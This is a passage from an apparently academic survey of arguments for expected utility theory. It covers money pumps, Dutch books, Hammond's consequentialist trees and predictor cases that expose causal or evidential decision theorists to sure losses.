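2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A without paying. But she would accept the third offer, since she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is then a choice between getting B and paying $1 to keep A. If a dollar matters less to her than the difference between A and B, she pays $1 to keep a car she already owns.

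This argument doesn't require her to trust that she would choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose she could refuse the first two offers without making a mistake. She would then still be rational at the third offer and take C, so refusing the second offer would have meant choosing C over B, which is a mistake. A rational buyer who reaches the second offer must therefore take B. But then refusing the first offer would mean choosing B over having A and paying $1, which is also a mistake, so she must accept it. If small sums never change her preferences between the cars, adding more offers can make her pay over $1,000,000.

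Gustafsson accepts the objection that paying the $1 is sensible, since she would otherwise end up with B. He says the irrationality is in her preferences, which prevent her from counting on keeping A for free. If she avoids the loss by giving up those preferences, the argument has succeeded.

She could also say that having A for $1 "when I could have had it for nothing" is a different outcome, which she likes less than B. Gustafsson replies with a rule much like Broome's, which allows a distinction between outcomes only if it is rational to care about it. He thinks it is irrational to care about being money-pumped for its own sake. At the first offer, she can still keep A for nothing. But once she has refused that offer, the dealer can no longer pump her, so she would choose between the cars as before and end up with B. This reply may be correct, but the argument now relies on both her loss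 and a claim about what it is reasonable to care about.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She therefore considers $0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back exactly $1 whatever the weather. If she were only 40% confident of each, a bookmaker could buy both bets from her for $0.80 and collect $1.

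The general result, as Thornley explains in *There are no coherence theorems*, is that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone if and only if her degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability. A similar result applies to people who don't revise their beliefs by conditional probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that she will get a job interview, and an 80% chance that she will get the job if she does. But if she learned that she had the interview, she would lower the 80% to 60%. A bookmaker can sell her two bets now:

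- For $0.80, a bet that pays $1 if she gets the job, with a refund if there is no interview.
- For $0.05, a bet that pays $0.10 if there is an interview.

If there is no interview, she loses $0.05. If there is one, the bookmaker buys back the bet on the job for $0.60, a price she now considers fair. She loses $0.20 on that bet and gains $0.05 on the other, for a net loss of $0.15.

In the rain example, the bookmaker can offer both bets at once, so the loss doesn't depend on a failure to look ahead. But anyone who saw the bets together would notice that they cost $1.20 and pay $1. The argument works only if the bettor values the pair at the sum of what she would pay for each bet separately. She would do this if she maximised expected utility and cared about small sums in proportion to their size, so a Dutch book is a weak reason for adopting expected utility. It also tests only beliefs, and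 the car buyer will lose money to the dealer even if her degrees of belief are perfect.

### Independence and Hammond's decision trees

A money pump against violations of independence uses the same idea. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, but prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam to one between Cardiff and Amsterdam. She has a free ticket that sends her to Bangkok on heads and Amsterdam on tails, and she knows that if the coin lands heads, the travel company will offer to swap Bangkok for Cardiff.

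She would accept that exchange, so her ticket amounts to a toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which she likes less than her original toss. She will therefore pay the company a small fee before the toss to withdraw the offer. But she could have had her original toss for free by planning to refuse Cardiff and then refusing it. The same money pump works on someone who makes the Allais choices, unless she is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson gives a longer pump for that case.

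The economist Peter Hammond derived independence without an exploiter. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers decision trees, in which some branching points are choices and others are chance events. He wants an agent's behaviour in every such tree to depend only on consequences. For our purposes, this comes to two conditions:

- **Same consequences, same result.** If two trees make the same consequences available with the same chances, her choices lead to the same result in both, whatever order the choices and chance events come in.
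- **Consistency in subtrees.** At any point in a tree, she does what she would do if the tree had started there.

Now suppose the traveller would choose Cardiff over Bangkok. In one tree, a coin toss sends her to Amsterdam on tails and lets her choose between Cardiff and Bangkok on heads. Consistency in subtrees requires her to choose Cardiff on heads, so she ends up with a toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam. In another tree, she must choose before the toss between "Cardiff on heads, Amsterdam on tails" and "Bangkok on heads, Amsterdam on tails". The first tree offers the same two results, so she must choose the one with Cardiff here too, as independence requires.

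Cyclic preferences violate the conditions too. Suppose the car buyer would take A if offered all three cars at once. We could instead let her either take B immediately or go on to choose between A and C. The same cars are available, so she must still end up with A. But to do that she has to choose A over C, and she prefers C to A. The same problem arises if she would take B or C from the three.

The conditions don't imply continuity, so Hammond has to assume it separately. Gustafsson's argument for continuity isn't quite a money pump, because it doesn't lead to a sure loss. Someone who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death of one in a trillion, or even one in a trillion trillion, which may be foolish.

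Critics of Hammond's theorem usually reject consistency in subtrees. The Allais draw, run in two stages, shows why. First the agent learns whether her ticket is one of the 89 on which her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. This second stage is the same whether the 89 tickets would have paid $1 million or nothing. But to end up with the results she prefers overall, she must take the certain million in the first case and gamble in the second. Her choice depends on what she would have won with tickets she now knows she doesn't have.

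She could instead give up the other condition and accept that the order of choices and chances affects her outcome. But then she will sometimes pay to stop herself from choosing later, as the traveller did. People who reject consistency in subtrees avoid such losses by making a plan and keeping to it. *On The Independence Axiom* similarly disputes that the threat of exploitation forces anyone to accept independence. A later section discusses whether it is rational to follow a plan that one would no longer choose.

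Machina defends letting the past matter with the example of a mother who would rather toss a coin than choose which of her children gets a treat. Suppose her daughter wins the toss. If only the mother's remaining options mattered, she would still prefer a toss to choosing, so she would toss again, which would be absurd.

Hammond's defenders can again count fairness among the consequences, since a second toss would be unfair to the daughter. But then they must again say where redescription should stop. Perea, in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, points out that someone may also care about what she or other people would have done in parts of the tree they never reached. If all of this counts as a consequence, almost any behaviour depends only on consequences, and the theorem rules out very little.

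In 2022 Hammond gave a version of the theorem in terms of regret. He showed that an agent can avoid regrettable consequences in all predictable circumstances if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a form of Savage's sure-thing principle. None of this helps us choose between evidential, causal and functional decision theory. The chances in Hammond's decision trees don't depend on what the agent will choose later, so the trees leave out predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem.

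### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that it was appropriate to treat the axiom as valid.

Someone with no preference between two things may be indifferent or may be unable to compare them. Thornley gives the example of an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the extra dollar, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

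Suppose she owns the egg. She has no preference against swapping it for the album, or against then swapping the album back for the egg and paying $1. She may therefore end up with the egg and $1 less. But her preferences don't require this, because she could just as reasonably refuse either swap.

Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down, a policy that removes even the possibility of loss. Having given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus $1. Thornley argues that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences if she knows what offers are coming, looks ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it rules out an option she prefers to everything else on offer. That option is worse than one she turned down, so by transitivity everything else on offer is also worse than the one she turned down. She would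 have foreseen this and avoided that position.

Gustafsson has a pump that is meant to force her to pay. She owns the egg and knows that someone will make up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Gustafsson argues that caution requires her to accept an offer if refusing could lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything better. At the third offer, refusing could leave her with the album minus $1, and the egg is no better than the album, so she should take the album. At the second, she has no preference between the album and the egg minus $2, so she might pay the $2. At the first, refusing could therefore cost her $2 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she pays $1, although she could have kept the egg without paying.

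Thornley's policy also works here. If she refuses to pay $1 for the egg, she will never pay $2 for it, so she can safely refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson replies that whether an option is rational can depend only on what she can still reach, so at the second offer it shouldn't matter that she turned down a better price. But this doesn't forbid the policy, because if neither choice at the second offer is irrational, she is free to make a habit of refusing. So Gustafsson must also assume that refusing the first offer is irrational even if she is certain that she won't pay the $2. He admits that this may seem puzzling, and suggests that this is because we assume that she would be irrational to break her habit, which would make the past matter again. But a person can be certain that she will do something without being required to do it, and there is little point in taking precautions against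 something that she knows she won't do.

So Thornley seems to be right that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated outcomes. He is arguing against a claim in the AI safety literature that advanced artificial agents must behave as expected utility maximisers because they would otherwise follow dominated strategies. He objects that no theorem proves this. The representation theorems aren't about dominated strategies, and money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions about how agents choose over time.

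Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. That is true of the arguments for the full-strength axioms, but the money pumps against the car buyer and the traveller don't need the assumption. Someone who can't compare some options, such as eggs and albums, therefore still has reason to avoid cyclic preferences.

Giving up completeness also causes a problem that doesn't involve exploitation. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, independence conflicts with Negative Dominance. This principle forbids preferring one lottery to another unless some prize in the first is preferable to some prize in the second.

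For example, suppose someone thinks an apple is worth between half an orange and two oranges, but can't be more precise. She can have four apples and four oranges, or toss a coin for ten apples or ten oranges. She doesn't prefer ten apples to the mixed bundle, because if an apple is worth half an orange, ten apples are worth five oranges and the bundle is worth six. Nor does she prefer ten oranges, because if an apple is worth two oranges, the bundle is worth twelve. But the toss gives her five apples and five oranges on average, so its expected value is higher than the bundle's at any rate of exchange. Expected utility is usually extended to incomplete preferences by the rule that she should prefer an option if it has higher expected utility under every admissible set of utilities. This rule satisfies independence, and under it she should prefer the toss, although she prefers neither of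 its prizes to the bundle.

### The long run

The long-run argument is about what usually happens to people who maximise expected utility. Suppose someone can pay £0.40 for a bet that pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet has an expected profit of £0.10. If she buys it ten times, she has a 37.7% chance of not making a profit. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the corresponding probabilities as 2.8% for 100 tosses and less than one in a million for 1,000. By the law of large numbers, her average profit is almost certain to approach the expected profit if she bets often enough. A similar result holds for a series of different choices if the uncertain events are independent and no probability or utility is too extreme.

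However, the argument fails when the result of one gamble determines how much an agent can stake on the next. Suppose a startup has a 20% chance of returning ten times an investment and otherwise loses all of it. On average, an investor gets back twice what she puts in. If she receives £100,000 each year for ten years and invests each payment in a different startup like this, she has an 89% chance of ending up with at least the £1,000,000 she could have saved. But if she starts with one sum and reinvests everything each year, she ends up with nothing unless all ten startups succeed, which has a probability of about one in ten million.

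A player's wealth can shrink towards nothing even if no single loss ruins her. Suppose each round of a gamble multiplies her wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The expected factor is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

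| $100 after 100 rounds | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected wealth | about $13,150 |
| Wealth after 50 wins and 50 losses | about $0.52 |

Only about 14% of players would be ahead after 100 rounds. The expected wealth is high because a few players win enormous sums. A player who staked only a quarter of her wealth each round would typically do better, since a win and a loss together would multiply her wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125.

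Expected utility theory doesn't tell anyone to maximise money, so this isn't a counterexample to it. If a player's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, for example, staking everything on the gamble lowers her expected utility, and she should refuse. But if her utility is proportional to her wealth, the theory tells her to stake everything every time. If she plays for long enough, she will then almost certainly end up with very little, which the long-run argument was supposed to show couldn't happen.

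The argument also can't establish that expected utility is right for an unrepeatable choice, such as whether to have a risky operation. Even in the coin-tossing case, it shows only that the policy with higher expected utility will probably do better. To recommend that policy, we need to decide how much a small chance of doing worse should count, which is the kind of question a decision theory is supposed to answer.

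### Losses that will never happen

Most people with cyclic preferences will never meet a dealer who knows exactly what they prefer. Those who do could avoid him, and a rich eccentric might even reward them for having such preferences. So it isn't obvious why a loss in an imaginary situation should count against someone's current preferences.

A common answer, which many philosophers find in Frank Ramsey's work on probability, is that the loss only makes an inconsistency visible. The woman who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain will pay $1.20 for two bets that are together worth exactly $1. She has put two prices on the same thing, which is a mistake even if no bookmaker ever takes advantage of it. Gustafsson similarly holds that being exploited by a money pump signals irrationality, and that the amount lost doesn't matter.

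This answer works better for Dutch books than for money pumps. In the betting case, we can describe the inconsistency without mentioning the loss, if we grant that the pair of bets is worth the sum of its parts. This is harder for the car buyer, because she compares each pair of cars on a different quality rather than putting two prices on one car. Her preferences look inconsistent only because they go round in a circle. Someone who sees nothing wrong with that needs to know what harm it does, and if the harm is only a symptom, we still need to say what is wrong.

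The philosopher John Cantwell thinks the harm itself is the justification, because only practical considerations can justify a way of making decisions. In his view, it isn't enough for a principle to seem obvious or to fit how people ordinarily talk about rational choice. He also holds that a loss can count against someone's preferences even if it never happens, as long as it would happen in a possible situation relevantly similar to her own. Similarly, a car's brakes can be unsafe even if its driver never has to stop suddenly.

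Cantwell accepts that a money pump gives an agent no practical reason to change her preferences if it works only in situations very unlike her own. He concludes that practical arguments can support only conditional rules, which tell people to satisfy some requirement if certain conditions hold, and not an unconditional rule such as "always maximise expected utility". A trader who deals all day with people looking for inconsistent prices has a much stronger reason to avoid cyclic preferences than someone who buys a car once every ten years.

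It is hard for Cantwell to say which situations are relevantly similar. If any possible situation counts, we can condemn almost any preferences, even those that satisfy every axiom, by imagining someone who punishes them. If only likely situations count, many people can keep their cyclic preferences. Gustafsson avoids the first problem by requiring that the exploiter offers only trades, that the agent knows about them in advance, and that she could have kept what she had for free. These restrictions are reasonable, but they are meant to ensure that the agent's own preferences are to blame for the loss. To defend the restrictions, we need some idea of what makes preferences defective apart from the losses they cause, and Cantwell thinks that only practical considerations can provide one.

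## Offers on which causal or evidential decision theorists lose

The dealers and bookmakers in the last section make money from people who break an axiom, without needing to predict anyone's choices. When a predictor is involved, people who satisfy every axiom can still lose money on similar offers if they follow a particular decision theory.

### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller with two boxes that cost $1 each. A buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and she put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he knows all of this. His profit depends on his choice and her prediction:

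| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose he uses CDT. His choice can't affect what is in the boxes, so he relies on his current probabilities for the three predictions: p₁ for box 1, p₂ for box 2 and p₀ for no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless the seller expected him to buy it, so the chance that it is full is p₀ + p₂. The chance that box 2 is full is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining is worth nothing, so he buys a box.

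But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. Buyers therefore lose $0.25 on average, since 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT uses this figure, so an evidential decision theorist declines the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer think FDT and other one-boxing theories give the same advice. The causal buyer also accepts the figure once he has paid, and wishes he had bought the other box. Deliberating until his beliefs settled wouldn't have helped him, because he would still have expected to gain at least $0.50, after the price, from at least one of the boxes.

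The loss here is only expected, because one buyer in four makes $2. The argument that buying is irrational assumes that the buyer should use the 75% to calculate his expectation, which causal decision theorists deny. But the case is more awkward for CDT than Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that the million was never available to her, whereas the buyer could have kept his dollar. The offer also gives other people a reason to seek out causal decision theorists and sell them boxes.

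### Ways for the buyer to escape

The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough. If she is right 51% of the time about which box he buys, she can put $2.02 in a box instead of $3. One of the boxes will then look to him worth at least a cent more than it costs, but he will lose about a cent on average. People seem to be at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure. By October 2020, one program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

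The buyer could let a coin choose the box. If the seller can't predict how the coin will land, the buyer will find money at least half the time and make a profit on average. However, CDT only permits him to toss the coin when both boxes look equally good, and never requires it. A seller who can see him toss a coin could also empty both boxes. Tossing would then cause a loss, so under CDT the buyer would go back to choosing a box himself.

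The rule that an act must still look best once the agent has chosen it doesn't help either, because none of his three options satisfies it. If he decides to buy nothing, for example, both boxes are probably full, so he should buy one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a more promising change. The buyer could use several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. He would then decline the offer but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Declining does not violate causal dominance, because neither purchase is better than declining in every state. The offer is therefore a bigger problem for CDT's use of a single probability for each state than for the dominance argument for two-boxing. But someone who chooses this way no longer maximises expected utility, which Joyce's theorem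 requires.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Because the two theories disagree about what to expect, Oesterheld and Conitzer add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

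On Monday, the buyer knows that he will use CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. He isn't making that choice yet, so he treats it like any other future event and predicts that he will lose $0.25 on average. He pays $0.20 to avoid this. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

An evidential decision theorist knows that she will decline on Tuesday, so she also declines on Monday and loses nothing. Someone who used EDT only on Monday, knowing that he would use CDT on Tuesday, would still pay the $0.20, so the loss is due to the choice on Tuesday.

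The argument needs the premise that a rational agent won't make a series of choices that is certain to leave him worse off than another series he could have made. A causal decision theorist can reply that the buyer never had a choice between the two series, and that on Monday he did the best he could given what he was going to do on Tuesday. The theorist might add that CDT's advice also changes in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends paying to become a one-boxer before the prediction but taking both boxes after it.

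Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in Newcomb's problem the agent loses her influence over the prediction between those two times. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller filled the boxes on Sunday. The buyer changes his view only because Tuesday's choice has become his present one. They also think it would be odd to accept expected utility because of Dutch books and then ignore this one. That argument doesn't apply to someone who accepts expected utility for other reasons, but the comparison with Newcomb's problem does seem to weaken the causal reply.

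On Tuesday, the buyer could instead follow whatever plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, because planning to buy nothing achieves the same result for free. But the seller has already filled the boxes by Monday, so CDT would favour a plan to buy one, and the buyer would still lose $0.25 on average.

Following earlier plans can also make a choice depend on whether someone faced a trivial decision beforehand. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have committed to at her first decision, she takes one box, because on Thursday she could still have influenced the prediction. If she had never had to decide about the peppermint, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would take both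 boxes.

### Newcomb insurance

In a problem from Ahmed's 2014 book, known as Newcomb insurance, the predictor puts $100 in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. After the agent chooses, but before she sees what she has won, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Neal sets out her total winnings:

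| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. By the time the agent bets, she has already chosen her boxes, so CDT and EDT both assign an 80% probability to the prediction being right. Betting "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and betting "wrong" is worth −$5, so she bets "right".

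Whether she took one box or both, she could have had $50 more by making the other choice and betting "wrong", whatever the predictor foresaw. She is therefore certain to do worse than she could have done, but she doesn't necessarily lose money, since taking both boxes and betting "right" guarantees a gain of $25.

An evidential decision theorist takes one box and bets "right", which is worth $85 to her, but she too gets $50 less than she would have got by taking both boxes and betting "wrong". Ahmed was defending EDT against the complaint that a one-boxer could always have done better by taking both boxes. If followers of CDT could also have done better in the insurance problem, the complaint is no reason to prefer CDT.

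According to a review of Ahmed's book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, this defence assumes that anyone who condemns a single choice because the agent knows that an alternative would have been better must condemn a sequence of choices on the same grounds. A causal decision theorist can reject this assumption because the agent would have had to change both her choice of boxes and her bet to get the extra $50, and at no time could she change both. At the second stage, changing only the bet would probably have cost her money.

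EDT has the advantage here of giving the agent the same advice at both stages. If she could choose her boxes and her bet together, EDT would still value one box and "right" at $85, more than any other combination. CDT recommends betting "right" when the time comes, but it would never recommend planning to do so, because each plan that includes that bet is $50 worse than some other plan in both states. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, attributes this conflict to the special perspective that CDT gives agents on acts they are considering. The agent ignores what her choice of boxes suggests about the prediction while she is making it, but afterward she uses that evidence as any observer would.

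Neal objects that someone who uses CDT to choose a whole plan will never settle on one, because leaning towards taking both boxes and saying "wrong" makes taking one box and saying "wrong" look better, and vice versa. He thinks such people would choose almost at random, so no ordinary predictor could be right about them often enough. He concludes that the problem could arise only if the predictor simulated people's thoughts.

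This objection is weaker against an agent who knows from the start that she will bet "right". Under CDT, she should take one box if she thinks the predictor more likely foresaw one-boxing, and both if she thinks it more likely foresaw two-boxing. Leaning towards either choice then gives her more reason to make it, so her choice could be stable enough to predict.

### Satan's Apple

Another case against CDT, from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), involves infinitely many choices but no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within an hour. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as she can.

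Suppose she is sure that taking or refusing one piece won't influence what she does later. If she is going to take only finitely many of the other pieces, one more does no harm. If she is going to take infinitely many, she will have to leave the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra piece. This reasoning applies to every piece, so she should take each one. She takes them all and is certain to lose the Garden, although she could have kept it by refusing every piece.

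A causal decision theorist can reply that this can't happen with finitely many pieces. If the penalty were for taking more than 100, Eve could take 100 and refuse the next, because that piece would determine whether she stays or leaves. In the infinite case, no single piece determines this. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that sure-loss arguments have no force when there are infinitely many choices.

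They also point out that Eve would be safe if she could bind herself, for example to take the first million pieces and no more. Merely planning to stop doesn't help, because once she has taken a million pieces she still has reason to take the next. They accept that an Eve who can't bind herself is rationally required to take every piece, but say she is punished for this inability, not for being irrational. To make this more plausible, they imagine a different adviser for each piece, each caring only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should reason in the same way.

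EDT can avoid the loss if the advisers think that they reason alike. Refusing his piece then makes adviser 37 more confident that the others will refuse theirs, so EDT gives him a reason to refuse. If he thinks that his choice is no evidence about theirs, EDT recommends taking the piece, as CDT does.

We can condemn Eve only if we assume that a decision rule is defective when it leads to disaster for someone who can't bind herself. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this premise, but Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that being unable to bind oneself doesn't excuse a decision rule. The same excuse would cover Monday's buyer, who could have kept his $0.20 by binding himself to buy nothing, and the car buyer with circular preferences, who could have kept her car for free by binding herself to refuse every offer. Anyone who uses it to defend Eve therefore has to explain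 why it doesn't also defend circular preferences. It is safer to reply that Eve's case is infinite, since that reply excuses neither buyer.

### Paying not to know

EDT also has difficulty with sequences of choices. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes an agent who faces Newcomb's problem with the usual sums. The experimenters will tell her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. The predictor has foreseen both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take one box.

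Suppose she uses EDT and knows that she will keep using it. If she learns what is in the box, her choice will no longer be evidence about the contents, so she will take both boxes whether it is full or empty. If she doesn't learn, she will take one box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, she therefore expects $11,000 if she doesn't pay, as a two-boxer does in the original problem. If she pays, she expects a one-boxer's $990,000 less the $1 fee.

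So she pays to avoid free information. If she had listened to the experimenters and still taken one box, she would have been $1 richer whatever the box contained. This shortfall is as certain as the buyer's loss on Monday, although she still expects to leave with a lot of money. A causal decision theorist doesn't pay, because she will take both boxes whatever she learns.

An evidentialist can reply that the information isn't free. Usually, learning something can't make an agent worse off by her own standards, since she can always ignore it. But this agent knows that she would respond to the information by taking both boxes, and people who take both usually find the opaque one empty. She pays the fee to avoid a later choice that she now thinks would be bad. If she could commit to one-boxing, she wouldn't pay.

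Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this makes the case less damaging to EDT. To call the agent irrational, we would again need a premise about sequences, and causal decision theorists reject such a premise when they defend Monday's buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer think EDT's change of advice is easier to defend because it has an obvious cause, since the agent learns what is in the box. She still loses the dollar, even though this explains why she changes her mind.

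Isaacs and Levinstein therefore offer a second case, in which there is no later choice to protect. Captors have tossed a fair coin and will release John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before doing either, they put him through two rounds in a cell and erase his memory after the first. In each round he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light in any later round red regardless of the coin. He is sure that he will decide the same way each time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

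If he won't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he will pay, he may have rigged the light he is looking at, so it is weaker evidence of tails. To put numbers on this, we can weight each result of the coin toss by how many red lights he could expect to see if it were true:

| | Red lights expected if tails | Red lights expected if heads | His confidence in tails |
|---|---|---|---|
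| He doesn't pay | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |
| He pays | 1.89 | 0.29 | about 87% |

Paying therefore makes him slightly less confident that his captors will torture him. If he cares much more about avoiding torture than about a dollar or two, EDT implies that he should pay. CDT and FDT imply that he should not, since his decision can't affect the coin. Paying is certain to leave him poorer and gives him only less alarming evidence.

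This argument needs only the premise that John shouldn't pay for something that can't change what happens to him, not a premise about sequences. A committed evidentialist already rejects a similar premise in Newcomb's problem, but there she can point out that one-boxers usually find a million dollars. In John's position, people who pay escape torture no more often than people who refuse, because the coin is fair in both cases.

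Her better reply is to question John's probabilities. Some philosophers think that when he sees a red light without knowing which round it is, he learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view he should be about 84% confident of tails whether or not he pays, and under EDT he should keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this would defeat their argument, so the case against EDT depends on an unresolved dispute about how to treat evidence when one doesn't know what time it is.

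## The argument that one-boxers end up richer

EDT has trouble with some sequences of choices, but in Newcomb's problem its followers leave with far more money than followers of CDT. In their best-known objection to two-boxing, evidentialists therefore ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. Philosophers call this objection "why ain'cha rich?", after the title of a 1981 paper by David Lewis.

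Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version that Ahmed and Price gave in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”* (2011). With the last step made explicit, it runs:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box receive more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. If one option foreseeably does better than another, it is irrational to choose the other.
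5. It is therefore irrational to take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

Nobody disputes that if the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. A lucky two-boxer can leave with $1,001,000, but the argument is about expected winnings. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the one-boxer argues that if a choice is rational once, it is rational every time one faces it, so she can judge it by its average result over many rounds.

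Causal decision theorists object to the fourth premise. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that an option's expected return, calculated in this way, is its expected utility under EDT, so the premise that people should maximise it presupposes that EDT is right. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer than two-boxers, and the evidentialist says this is because one-boxers choose rationally and two-boxers don't. A causal decision theorist has to explain the difference in some other way.

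### Comparing people and comparing options

Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor is right about 990 people in each group. The one-boxers receive $990 million between them. The two-boxers receive $11 million, most of which goes to the ten people the predictor got wrong. We can also work out what the members of each group would have received if they had chosen differently and the contents of their boxes had stayed the same:

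| | Average received | Average if they had chosen the other option |
|---|---|---|
| People who took one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| People who took both | $11,000 | $10,000 |

Evidentialists compare what the two groups received. Causal decision theorists compare the two figures in each row and find that every one-boxer gave up $1,000 and every two-boxer gained $1,000. The comparisons favour different choices because the one-boxers' opaque boxes held $990,000 on average, while the two-boxers' held $10,000.

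The conflict remains even if the predictor never errs. Some people think one-boxing is then plainly rational, since the agent is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an oversimplification, because a one-boxer would still have received $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. An evidentialist will answer that nobody receives $1,001,000 with such a predictor.

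The result also depends on whom we average over. In Neal's Toronto example, where everyone's boxes have the same contents, two-boxers always end up richer than one-boxers in the same city. One-boxers end up richer only if we average over many such cities, some with mostly one-boxers and others with mostly two-boxers. An evidentialist can defend the wider average by pointing out that the agent doesn't know which kind of city she lives in, but this defense relies on a claim about her evidence, not just on the observation that one-boxers are richer.

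### Rewards for irrationality

Gibbard and Harper argue that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards people she expects to choose irrationally. Lewis accepted this explanation and said that the irrational choice is "richly pre-rewarded". He looked for a case that would put evidentialists in the same position as two-boxers and concluded that there couldn't be one, because EDT would recommend any option that an evidentialist was certain had been richly pre-rewarded.

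Wells supports this explanation with a variation in which an observer looks at people's eyes the day before they choose. The observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people she judges to have blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Suppose blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer but forgoes $1,000 a month, while Green could not have done any better. Now suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans people's brains and predicts one-boxing for those with a certain neural property. According to Wells, one-boxers are rich for the same reason as Blue, since most of them have the property that the predictor rewards.

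The two cases differ for an evidentialist because the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is evidence about it. Blue and Green already know their own eye colour, so their choices give them no new evidence about the opaque box, and EDT and CDT agree that each should take both boxes.

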